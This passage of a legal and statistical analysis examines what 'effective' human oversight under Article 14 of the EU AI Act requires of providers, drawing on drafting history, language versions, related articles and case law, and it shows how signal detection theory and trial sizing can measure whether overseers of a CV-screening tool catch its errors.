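Melanie Fink, an associate professor of European law at Leiden, reaches a similar list from a legal perspective in a May 2026 commentary chapter on Article 14. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* summarises the chapter as organising the requirements around three markers: the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system, and working environment. The first two resemble causal power and epistemic access. The third covers conditions such as time, and Fink warns that officials who are formally responsible but lack time or understanding have been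 set up to fail.

Fink also says that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, which is the task a results reading would measure, and are better at providing procedural safeguards, such as hearing the person affected. This is a reason not to make a provider's compliance depend on overseers catching a high share of errors. Error detection is still part of the article, however, because point (a) expressly mentions "detecting and addressing anomalies".

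*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of human involvement by their causal role. Involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without it, and corrective if the process runs by itself but the person can stop or change it. Baum and Laux classify human oversight as corrective. They also require that the overseer be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene to reduce risks substantially.

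The recruiter in the CV-screening example is a gate, since no applicant gets an interview or a rejection until she clicks. On Baum and Laux's account, she is an overseer only if she can also stand back from the recommendations and correct them, and they warn that combining the two roles invites automation bias. They say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, but they read "effectively overseen" as requiring a genuine capacity to intervene. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failed oversight, states that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override, not that a human be present.

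*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by its results: how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It distinguishes three levels of ambition. At the lowest, people take over when the system fails. At the next, they detect its errors and decide whether to override it. At the highest, people and system together perform better than either would alone. The paper proposes a framework for designing and evaluating oversight as a whole, including the deployer's organisation, and does not claim that Article 14 makes the provider answerable for all of it.

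Kevin Baum, Johann Laux or both co-wrote five of these six works, namely the papers by Sterz and colleagues, Laux and Ruschemeier, Baum and Laux, Gaube and colleagues, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues. Because these five come from one closely connected group of researchers and only Fink's comes from outside it, the agreement among the six would give a court less support than agreement among six independent sources.

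### Paragraph 5 and the word "ensure"

Paragraph 5, in the text reproduced by the European Commission, uses a stronger verb for remote biometric identification. It requires measures that "ensure" that two people confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Measures that let a deployer act after only one confirmation have failed, however carefully the provider chose them.

This resembles an obligation of result, but the required result is that a procedure be carried out. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each of two checkers wrongly confirms 30 of them. If their mistakes are independent, about 9 false matches get past both. If the same blurred photographs mislead both checkers, as many as 30 could. The required procedure has taken place in either case, and paragraph 5 sets no limit on how many false matches may get through. In Baum and Laux's terms, the two checkers are gates,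 which paragraph 5 adds to the oversight that the rest of the article requires.

The contrast is a strong argument against the results reading. The drafters used "ensure" elsewhere but chose "are enabled" for paragraph 4, and even where they wrote "ensure", they required that identifications be confirmed, not that they be correct. The Commission had also considered a broader rule. Its 2020 White Paper on AI listed, as one possible measure, that an output should take effect only after a human had reviewed and validated it. Griesel and Matschak note that Article 14 does not seem to make this a general requirement.

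The contrast does not help choose between the features and capability readings. Guaranteeing that two people will act requires more than giving them the ability to act, but that may still require more than supplying a button.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The word "effectively" has been in paragraph 1 of Article 14 since the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but the wording around it changed before the Act became law in 2024. The European Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, and negotiators then agreed on the final text.

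| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | "effectively overseen" | "effectively overseen", as proportionate to the risks | "effectively overseen" |
| Capacities and limitations, point (a) | "fully understand" | "sufficiently understand" the relevant ones | "properly understand" the relevant ones |
| Qualifier in paragraph 4 | as appropriate to the circumstances | as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances | as appropriate and proportionate |

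The change from "fully" to "properly" lowers the standard. Griesel and Matschak say Parliament softened the wording because complete understanding would hardly be achievable with partly autonomous systems. If they are right, lawmakers were probably thinking of what people would actually understand, which counts against the features reading. A provider can usually supply very full documentation, but an overseer cannot understand everything in it.

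Another change in point (a) favours providers. The 2021 proposal required overseers to be able to monitor the system "so that" signs of anomalies "can be detected and addressed as soon as possible". The final text says "including in view of detecting and addressing" them, which describes a purpose and drops "as soon as possible".

The drafting history of proportionality is more balanced. Parliament wanted to add a proportionality qualifier to "effectively overseen" in paragraph 1. Griesel and Matschak report that the negotiators moved much of this idea to paragraph 3, which requires commensurate measures. Paragraph 4 has its own qualifier, but "effectively" has none. A strict reader could conclude that providers may choose proportionate measures, but that the measures together must always provide effective oversight. The practical difference may be small, because what counts as effective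 also depends on the context.

Parliament also proposed that providers should ensure that overseers are made aware of automation or confirmation bias. Negotiators did not adopt this in Article 16, which lists providers' obligations. Defenders of a narrow duty can argue that lawmakers considered making providers answerable for awareness and declined. But a modified version remains as a duty to ensure AI literacy among a provider's own staff and others who work with AI systems on its behalf. Griesel and Matschak find this sensible because those are the people a provider can instruct. On their account, the negotiators were limiting whom a provider must train, without deciding how well its interface must work.

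EU courts give drafting history some weight, but usually as support for other arguments. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), Case C-583/11 P, the Court of Justice said that a provision's origins may be relevant to its interpretation, and it relied partly on the history of a treaty article to decide what "regulatory act" meant. In *Antonissen* (1991), Case C-292/89, it refused to rely on a declaration in the Council's minutes because the wording of the legislation did not refer to it. The successive versions of Article 14 can therefore be used as evidence of its meaning, but theories about why negotiators preferred one word to another carry less weight unless the final text supports them.

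### The French and German versions

The French version of paragraph 1 requires that the design allow "un contrôle effectif". "Effectif" often means real as opposed to nominal, so a French reader might ask whether the oversight is genuine. The German version says that people must be able to oversee the system "wirksam". This is closer to "efficace", the French word for successful in producing an effect, so a German reader might ask instead whether the oversight works.

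The versions also differ on "are enabled". In French, overseers "ont la possibilité" (have the possibility or opportunity) of doing the things listed in paragraph 4, which is close to Griesel and Matschak's formula. In German, they must be "in der Lage" (in a position) to do them, which more naturally describes an actual ability. If 70 of 100 trained recruiters misread a percentage, one could still say in French that they had the possibility of reading it correctly, but it would be harder to say in German that they were "in der Lage" to do so.

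In *CILFIT* (1982), Case 283/81, the Court of Justice held that all language versions of EU law are equally authentic and that interpreting it involves comparing them. Where they diverge, the Court held in *Bouchereau* (1977), Case 30/77, that they must be interpreted uniformly, based on the purpose and general scheme of the rules. A provider therefore could not rely on "possibilité" alone, nor an authority on "in der Lage" alone. If the difference mattered to a case, the court would have to decide which meaning fits the rest of the Act.

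## What the structure and purpose of the Act imply

If the French "possibilité" and the German "in der Lage" differ in meaning, a court has to decide which meaning fits the rest of the Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of the code for general-purpose AI models, applies two general principles of EU law alongside wording, context and purpose. Proportionality keeps burdens in line with the rule's aim, and *effet utile* favours an interpretation that gives the rule practical effect.

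### What counts as a "result" in product-safety law

The AI Act follows the model of EU product legislation, in which lawmakers set "essential requirements" and manufacturers choose the technical solution. According to the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), these requirements set "the results to be attained" or identify hazards that the manufacturer must address.

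The word "results" need not support the results reading. The Blue Guide's examples of what essential requirements cover include mechanical resistance, flammability and radioactivity, which are properties of a product. A rule on flammability limits how easily a fabric burns, so a curtain maker's compliance depends on the fabric, not on whether a customer's curtains have caught fire. On this model, the result that Article 14 requires is a system that people can oversee effectively.

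A product has a property of this sort only in relation to its users. To test a child-resistant bottle cap, for example, testers hand it to a panel of children and count how many get it open. The manufacturer is responsible for the cap, but one child opening a bottle at home does not prove the cap was defective. Testers could similarly give a CV-screening tool to a panel of recruiters and measure whether they can oversee it.

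Timing also counts against the results reading. According to the Blue Guide, the assessment of a product depends on the state of technical know-how when it goes on the market. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) likewise state that a high-risk system must conform when the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Nobody can know at that point how many errors recruiters will miss when they later use the system.

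One good answer from supporters of the results reading is that Article 14(2), like some other essential requirements, states a protection objective, which is to prevent or minimise risks. The required result might then be less harm rather than a property of the product. But the Blue Guide also explains that lawmakers word essential requirements so that assessors can check conformity even without a harmonised standard. Before sale, an assessor could only check a forecast of harm, which would depend on how well representative overseers perform.

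The Blue Guide also partly supports the features reading, because essential requirements may concern a product's design or its instructions, and an override button is part of the design. However, a fixed list of controls is a technical solution, which this model leaves to the manufacturer. Article 14 names only one device, the "stop" button, and allows "a similar procedure" instead. Even a harmonised standard is only one way to meet an essential requirement and never replaces it. A provider that included every feature in a future oversight standard would be presumed to conform, but the Act would still require that people can oversee the system.

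The Blue Guide is a Commission notice that does not bind the Court of Justice, and it predates the Act by two years. It deals mainly with physical hazards, which are easier to test than threats to fundamental rights. It is good evidence of how product law normally works, but lawmakers could have departed from that pattern for AI.

### Whether a provider must show how much oversight reduces risk

Article 9, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to run a risk management system throughout a high-risk system's life. They must identify and evaluate the known and foreseeable risks and adopt measures against them. The residual risk after those measures must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Before sale, providers must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined in advance. The tests must also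 ensure that the system complies with the other requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14.

Oversight is one way for a provider to reduce risk, though not the first. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, the risk management standard EN 18228 puts safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. If the residual risk is unacceptable, the provider may not sell the system. VDE says that Article 9 sets no such order, but Article 9(5) comes close, since it calls for design changes as far as technically feasible and control measures for risks that providers cannot eliminate. An override button would be a protective measure, while a leaflet on automation bias would count as information and training.

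If a provider relies on overseers to make the residual risk acceptable, it needs to know how much they reduce it. Suppose the provider of the CV-screening tool decides that the risk is acceptable only if no more than 50 of 10,000 final decisions are wrong. The tool makes 200 errors. Write *e* for the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then:

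*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the errors recruiters miss, and the second covers the errors they introduce. If recruiters wrongly reverse 10 correct recommendations, they can miss at most 40 of the tool's errors, so they need a hit rate of 80 per cent.

| Tool errors caught, out of 200 | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Wrong final decisions | Within the limit of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
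| None, because nobody checks | 200 | 0 | 200 | No |
| 20 | 180 | 10 | 190 | No |
| 150 | 50 | 10 | 60 | No |
| 160 | 40 | 10 | 50 | Yes |

Even if recruiters catch 150 errors, the tool still falls outside the provider's own limit. A provider that has only documented its override button cannot tell which row describes its product.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, expects measurement of this kind. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* recommends that providers use tests with suitable metrics and thresholds to show that risk measures are effective. On human oversight, it calls for standards that lead to "verifiable outcomes" and set criteria for testing how well oversight measures prevent and minimise risk, "involving natural persons as required". This advice to standards bodies is not legally binding, and "as required" does not specify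 when people must take part. The JRC also accepts that standards may not be able to prescribe the right oversight measures for every system.

A provider could try to avoid the calculation by not counting oversight as a way of reducing risk. It would argue that 200 wrong decisions in 10,000 are acceptable even if nobody checks them, so Article 9 does not require it to measure the recruiters' performance. That argument is legitimate if the error rate is acceptable, but that is hard to claim about people's access to jobs, and harder still about drug doses. The provider would still have to comply with Article 14, which applies to every high-risk system.

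A more serious objection to using Article 9 as a guide to Article 14 is that a provider that never measures its overseers' performance may breach Article 9 without breaching Article 14. The duty to test for compliance with Article 14 doesn't show what Article 14 requires, because a tester must already know that. And the thresholds in Article 9(8) might concern only the system's own accuracy, since the paragraph does not mention overseers.

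Because of these points, Article 9 does not settle the question alone, but the two articles are closely connected. Article 14(2) directs oversight in particular at risks that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements, and Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how the requirements work in combination. It would be strange if a provider could assume that recruiters will catch 160 errors when it calculates residual risk, yet satisfy Article 14 with an interface that lets them catch only 20.

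Article 9 gives the outcome-based reading much less support. The tests have to take place before sale, and the provider chooses the thresholds, so the Act sets no rate at which overseers must catch errors. The provider then uses data from post-market monitoring to evaluate the risks again. If recruiters do worse in use than in the trial, the provider has to reconsider its measures, but the poor results do not by themselves prove that it broke the law when it sold the system.

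### Who controls the conditions of oversight

An employer decides how many recruiters to hire, how long they spend on each application and whether to reward them for speed. Under a results reading, any of these choices could put the provider in breach. The UNIDROIT factor on the other party's influence reflects the same concern in contract law.

The structure of the Act strengthens this argument because Article 26 imposes duties directly on deployers. EU product legislation normally creates no duties for end-users, even professional ones, as the Blue Guide explains. An employer's duties towards workers who use a machine, for example, come from separate workplace-safety directives, which require suitable equipment, information and training. Since lawmakers made deployers responsible for ensuring that overseers are competent and properly supported, they had less reason to hold the provider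 responsible for everything that happens in use. Article 26 also protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, which the provider has no power to take away.

But Article 26(3) preserves that freedom "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", and under Article 14(3)(b) the provider is responsible for choosing those measures. For the CV-screening tool, they might include a minimum time per application, a daily limit for each recruiter and a second reader for rejections. A provider fails in its own duty if it identifies no such measures when oversight cannot work without them, or if it demands something no ordinary employer could do, such as an hour's review of every CV.

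The provider also has to deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse, and rushed reviews are easy to foresee. Reviewing 10,000 applications takes 500 hours at three minutes each, but only about 28 hours at ten seconds each. Employers buy screening tools largely to save time, so a provider can expect some employers to rush the reviews.

A sentence in the manual may not protect the provider. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot escape high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. The passage concerns classification, but the Commission adds that a system's intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use, also matters to compliance with the high-risk requirements. By the same logic, a provider would have a weak defence if it required three minutes per application in its manual but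 promised in its brochure to cut 500 hours of work to 28.

Some working conditions are also partly within the provider's control. The provider could design the tool to keep the "accept" button inactive until the recruiter has opened the CV, or to alert the employer when reviews become implausibly fast. But the provider cannot use the tool's design to give the employer more recruiters or stop a manager from punishing those who disagree with the tool. Article 9(3) reflects this limit, because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce by developing or designing the system, or by supplying adequate technical information.

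Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, regard the resulting gap as a weakness of the Act. They conclude that the Act only partly supports fair decisions. Their reasons include how it divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight. A results reading would give providers a strong incentive to care about their customers' staffing but no authority over it, so better rules for deployers would be a more direct remedy.

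The argument from control therefore applies to a provider whose customer ignores sensible and well-publicised conditions, but not to one that designed for conditions it had no reason to expect. It is weaker where one organisation is both provider and deployer, such as a bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use. The bank controls the interface and the staffing, so holding it responsible for the results would not be unfair in the same way. But the wording of Article 14 is the same for the bank as for a software vendor, and Article 26 already covers the bank's failures as a deployer.

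### Systems that comply and still present a risk

Two provisions on market surveillance distinguish a breach of the Act from a bad outcome. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, a national authority with sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. The article's definition of risk, taken from the EU's market surveillance regulation, covers potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. If the system does not comply, the authority requires corrective action.

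Article 82 applies when the authority finds that the system complies but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority must then require the relevant operator, which may be the provider or the deployer, to remove that risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 82*). The Commission then reviews the national measure and decides whether it is justified.

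Suppose recruiters catch 160 of the CV-screening tool's 200 errors in a careful trial. A year after the sale, a government unexpectedly renames most vocational qualifications. The tool misreads the new names, recruiters do not know them either, and they now catch only 40 of 200 errors. An authority could find that the provider complied with Article 14, because ordinary recruiters were able to oversee the system it sold, and still use Article 82 to require an update. Under a results reading, the provider would be in breach of Article 14, although it had done nothing wrong before the sale.

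Article 82 therefore shows that a harmful system has not necessarily broken the Act. A results reading is still possible, because lawmakers could have required a certain hit rate in use and kept Article 82 for other dangers, or for systems whose few remaining errors are exceptionally serious. Article 82 also reveals little about what lawmakers thought of human oversight in particular, since Decision No 768/2008/EC, the template for EU product laws, already contained a similar provision for compliant products. But it removes one practical reason for adopting the results reading, because authorities can deal with a dangerous system without first proving a breach.

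The capability reading fits Article 82 easily, since it already allows for overseers missing errors they were able to catch. The features reading fits too, and its supporters might argue that Article 82 makes it unnecessary to read a usability test into Article 14. If nurses need 40 seconds to reach an override button that works for only 20, for example, the authority could step in under Article 82.

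That would use an exceptional power in place of an ordinary requirement. The provider of the infusion system could have found the defect with a stopwatch before the first sale. If the system nevertheless complied, the provider could lawfully sell it until an authority had noticed the danger, evaluated the system, consulted the national body responsible for fundamental rights and ordered a change. Article 82 makes more sense as a backstop for risks that remain after the provider has met a meaningful requirement.

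### Human involvement and high-risk classification

Under the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system from the high-risk rules. Annex III classifies systems by intended purpose, and the Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change that purpose. A tool intended to screen job applicants still has that purpose if a recruiter signs off each decision. The draft therefore treats human oversight as a condition of complying with the high-risk rules.

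Human involvement can indirectly affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The type and degree of human involvement may help show that a system's task is that limited. But the European Commission says that a provider cannot obtain the exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", and that authorities should interpret the exemptions narrowly. Systems that profile people, as many CV-screening tools do, cannot be exempted.

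The Commission's draft classifies a system by its purpose, so the classification would stay the same even if a recruiter caught every error. This reasoning does not show that the Commission considers nominal oversight worthless or would reject the features reading. Calling oversight a "prerequisite for compliance" fits all three readings, because each treats Article 14 as mandatory.

One exemption covers tools that detect departures from earlier decision-making patterns, provided they are not meant to replace or influence a previous human assessment "without proper human review". The word "proper" implies that some human reviews do not count. Lawmakers evidently knew that a person can be part of the process without reviewing properly, but they did not define proper review here.

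### Fundamental rights and practical effectiveness

Article 14 protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and the Court of Justice has already dealt with human review in that context. Corrêa and colleagues cite two judgments that link meaningful human intervention to fairness. In Case C-817/19 (2022), on the automated screening of airline passengers, the Court noted that human checks in 2018 and 2019 had found that at least five out of six people flagged by the system were false matches. It said that the suitability of the screening depended essentially on those checks working properly. In Case C-634/21 (2023), it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the borrower could have been left without protection because the lender formally made the final decision.

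Neither judgment interprets Article 14 or concerns the maker of a product, but in both cases the Court looked at how a decision was actually made, not just at whether a person took part. A court that took the same approach to Article 14 would be unlikely to accept an override button that overseers cannot use. The principle of practical effectiveness supports the same conclusion, since the features reading would let a provider satisfy a rule on effective oversight with a system that nobody can effectively oversee.

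It is hard to know how far this principle extends. If protecting applicants justifies asking whether recruiters can catch errors, it might also justify requiring that they do catch them, since missed errors can harm applicants. The wording of Article 14 sets one limit, because "can be" and "are enabled" do not require a particular outcome. Proportionality sets another, because the Act also aims to support innovation, and few companies would sell a hiring tool if they had to guarantee the work of every customer's staff.

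The Digital Omnibus imposes a duty between these extremes. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not intended for that purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. The provider therefore needs evidence that its safeguards work, but it does not have to guarantee that no such image will ever appear. A capability reading of Article 14 would have much the same structure.

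Providers can reply that lawmakers stated this standard for intimate images and did not add it to Article 14. They can also point out that the Omnibus relaxed the AI literacy duty, so organisations must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. But lawmakers made that change expressly and did not change "effectively overseen". The European Union also states that the amendments should not reduce the level of protection that the Act seeks to achieve. This is only modest evidence against a narrow reading, because lawmakers may not have considered Article 14 when they drafted the Omnibus.

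Fundamental rights also affect what a provider would have to measure under the capability reading. Corrêa and colleagues give three reasons for human oversight: correcting errors and bias, making someone accountable, and allowing for individual circumstances. A hit rate is a poor measure of the last two, which both require an overseer with a real ability to depart from the output.

Even for errors and bias, an average can mislead. Suppose recruiters in a trial catch 150 of the tool's 200 errors, but 40 of those errors affect applicants with disabilities, and the recruiters catch only 10 of these. They catch 75 per cent of errors overall, but 87.5 per cent of those affecting other applicants and 25 per cent of those affecting applicants with disabilities. A provider that reported only the overall rate would not have shown that recruiters can protect the applicants most exposed to discrimination.

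## How to measure whether overseers catch errors

Both the capability reading and the results reading depend on how well overseers perform. The share of errors they catch (the hit rate) means little without the share of sound outputs they wrongly flag (the false-alarm rate). In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. The theory separates how well people can distinguish errors from sound outputs and how readily they report an error. The researchers count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, and they consider reliable error detection crucial to effective oversight.

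### Four outcomes and two measures

When a recruiter reviews a recommendation from the CV-screening tool, there are four possible outcomes:

- a hit, if she reverses a wrong recommendation;
- a miss, if she accepts a wrong one;
- a false alarm, if she reverses a right one;
- a correct rejection, if she accepts a right one.

The last term is awkward here because it refers to the recruiter correctly rejecting the suspicion that the tool made an error, not to rejecting an applicant.

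The theory assumes that the recruiter finds each recommendation more or less suspicious and reverses it when her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some look plausible, and some correct ones look odd. In the simplest version of the theory, the suspicion levels for wrong and correct recommendations form two overlapping bell curves of the same width.

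Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A tester can calculate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate))

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(10%) is about −1.28 and *z*(3%) is about −1.88. A recruiter who reverses 3% of recommendations at random has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 3%, so her *d′* is zero. Her *c* is positive if she is reluctant to reverse recommendations and negative if she reverses them readily.

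According to OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, accuracy reflects both how well people can distinguish two states of the world and how cautiously they respond. In the CV-screening example, 98.1 per cent of final decisions were right, but a recruiter who accepted everything without looking would have scored 98 per cent.

### The CV-screening tool before and after a redesign

Suppose the provider responds to the poor hit rate by adding a banner to every recommendation, warning that it may be wrong. Over the next six months, the tool again makes 10,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong. The recruiters now reverse 100 of the wrong ones, but also 294 of the right ones.

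| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 20 | 100 |
| Misses | 180 | 100 |
| False alarms | 10 | 294 |
| Correct rejections | 9,790 | 9,506 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | about 0.1% | 3% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | about 1.80 | about 1.88 |
| Criterion, *c* | about 2.18 | about 0.94 |
| Wrong final decisions | 190 | 394 |

The banner has mainly lowered the recruiters' threshold for reversing a recommendation, so they reverse more correct recommendations as well as more incorrect ones. They catch five times as many errors, which a provider could truthfully advertise, but their ability to recognise an error has barely changed. With only 200 errors in each period, a difference of 0.08 in *d′* is well within what chance could produce.

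The number of wrong decisions has doubled because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Raising the hit rate by one percentage point removes two wrong decisions, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point adds 98. If the redesign had instead helped recruiters recognise errors, so that the hit rate rose to 50 per cent and false alarms stayed at 10, *d′* would have risen to about 3.08 and only 110 decisions would have been wrong.

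These totals assume that reversing a right recommendation always produces a wrong decision, and that reversing a wrong one always produces a right one. The assumption is reasonable when the only options are to interview or reject and one of them is correct. It fails for a borderline applicant whom a sensible employer might either interview or reject, and when there are many possible answers. For example, a nurse who notices that a proposed drug dose is too high may replace it with one too low, so a test of the infusion system should record separately whether she detects the error and whether she corrects it.

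### From caught errors to reduced harm

The doubled total doesn't prove the redesign made things worse, since the errors may differ in seriousness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that act as overseers, recommends weighing the seriousness of a miss against that of a false alarm. In its example, half of 1,000 items are flawed. Giving the overseer a detailed record of how the work was done reduces the miss rate from 1.4 per cent to zero but raises the false-alarm rate from 39 to 60 per cent. The detailed record is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about fifteen times as serious as a false alarm.

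By the same calculation, the recruiters' redesign prevents 80 misses and adds 284 false alarms, so it reduces total harm only if a miss does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. That depends on what the false alarms lead to. Interviewing an unsuitable applicant takes some of the employer's time, but denying a suitable applicant an interview does the same kind of harm as the tool's own wrongful rejections. A tester therefore needs to count wrong interviews and wrong rejections separately.

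Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. Their three levels of ambition are handover, error detection and synergy, and each requires a different measurement.

Handover is needed when, for example, the CV-screening tool cannot read a file, so the recruiter has to notice the failure and assess the applicant herself. A tester could measure how often recruiters take over when they should, and how quickly.

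Signal detection theory applies most directly to error detection. Gaube and colleagues add that success depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A low hit rate alone is not enough to determine which of these failed. Gaube and colleagues suggest asking whether overseers have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, if a hiring tool leaves a qualification out of its summary of an applicant's file and the screen shows only that summary, even an excellent recruiter cannot detect the error.

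Synergy means that people and system together outperform either alone. Before the redesign, the recruiters and the tool together made 190 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than the 200 the tool made alone. To establish synergy, the provider would also need to know how many mistakes the recruiters make without the tool. After the redesign, the recruiters and the tool made 394 wrong decisions, which rules out synergy if all mistakes count equally, although error detection improved. Article 14 mentions detecting and addressing anomalies, which fits the middle level, but its wording does not require synergy.

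Under a definition based on harm, oversight can become harmful because the tool improves, even if the overseers are as good at spotting errors as before. Suppose the provider improves the tool so that it makes only 20 errors in 10,000, while the recruiters keep their original hit rate of 10 per cent and false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. They now catch 2 errors and introduce about 10. The employer ends up with about 28 wrong decisions instead of the 20 it would have made by accepting everything, so oversight that was slightly useful is now harmful. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human to a decision process does not inherently produce better outcomes, and this example shows one way that can happen. A test result for an old version of a system may therefore be a poor guide to the benefit of overseeing a new one.

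### How large a trial must be

A provider can measure overseers' performance before sale by running a trial. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers check whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Such studies require expertise in experiments with people, and it is unclear how often a provider should repeat them after the system or its overseers change.

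Suppose the provider wants to show that recruiters catch more than 80 per cent of errors. It plants known errors among the recommendations and counts how many the recruiters reverse. For 95 per cent one-sided confidence, the trial must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing recruiters whose true hit rate is only 80 per cent. The chance that such recruiters catch all of 14 planted errors is 0.8 to the power of 14, or 4.4 per cent, so a perfect score on 14 errors is enough. Thirteen errors would be too few, because the chance would be 5.5 per cent. If the provider wants to allow one miss, it must plant 22 errors.

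These minimum trials need few planted errors, but many good designs fail them. Recruiters with a true hit rate of 90 per cent have only a 23 per cent chance of catching all 14 errors. With 90 planted errors and up to 11 misses allowed, their chance of passing rises to 81 per cent.

| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if true hit rate is 80% | Chance of passing if true hit rate is 90% | Cases needed if 2% are wrong |
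|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 23% | 700 |
| 22 | 1 | 4.8% | 34% | 1,100 |
| 90 | 11 | 3.8% | 81% | 4,500 |

The last column shows how many recommendations the recruiters would have to review if errors were as rare in the trial as in normal use. At three minutes each, 700 cases take 35 hours. The provider should divide them among several recruiters, because the capability reading concerns a representative group.

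The calculation treats each planted error as an independent test. If 14 recruiters all catch the same obvious error, the provider learns a lot about that error but little about others. Similarly, testing one recruiter on 14 errors reveals little about her colleagues. A trial with few recruiters or few kinds of error therefore needs more data than the table suggests, or a statistical analysis that accounts for repeated results from the same recruiter or the same kind of error.

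Measuring the hit rate for a subgroup requires an even larger trial. In the earlier example, 40 of the tool's 200 errors affected applicants with disabilities. To show a hit rate above 80 per cent for those errors, the provider needs at least 14 of them in the trial. They occur in only 0.4 per cent of cases, so a trial in which errors occur at their natural rate would need about 3,500 cases.

The provider must also measure false alarms, and it needs many cases to show that they are rare. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, it needs 299 correct recommendations, none of which the overseers reverse. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, close to the recruiters' original rate, it needs about 3,000.

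Small trials also produce unreliable values of *d′*. A perfect hit rate would make *d′* infinite, so researchers often replace that rate with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of errors in the trial. With 14 errors, the adjusted hit rate is about 96.4 per cent. The reported *d′* then depends partly on the size of the trial, so a provider should publish the raw counts with it.

### Why densely planted errors can flatter the result

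People are less likely to report a target when targets are rare, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding by Wolfe and colleagues that the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent when they reduced the share of cases containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent. A provider could save time by planting 14 errors among 28 recommendations, which take less than an hour and a half to review, but this test may underestimate how often overseers miss errors when errors are rare.

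The low-prevalence effect is mostly a change in the criterion, which is how readily people report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and simulated baggage. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with a standardised difference of 1.80 in the criterion. The average difference in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, was 0.13 and not statistically significant.

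For the CV-screening tool, this could turn a failing result into a pass. Suppose the recruiters' *d′* is 1.88 throughout. In a trial where half the recommendations are wrong, they might place their threshold at the midpoint (*c* = 0) and catch about 83 per cent of errors. In normal use, the same recruiters would catch 50 per cent if *c* were 0.94 and about 11 per cent if it were 2.18. The provider's hit rate would be accurate only for the trial conditions, which no employer will reproduce.

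The false-alarm rate would reveal the problem. With their threshold at the midpoint, the recruiters would reverse about 17 per cent of correct recommendations. Over six months of normal use, that would mean about 1,700 wrong reversals, which an employer would be unlikely to tolerate. A provider that plants errors densely should therefore report *d′* and the false-alarm rate, and run a second trial with errors at a realistic frequency to find out where recruiters set their threshold.

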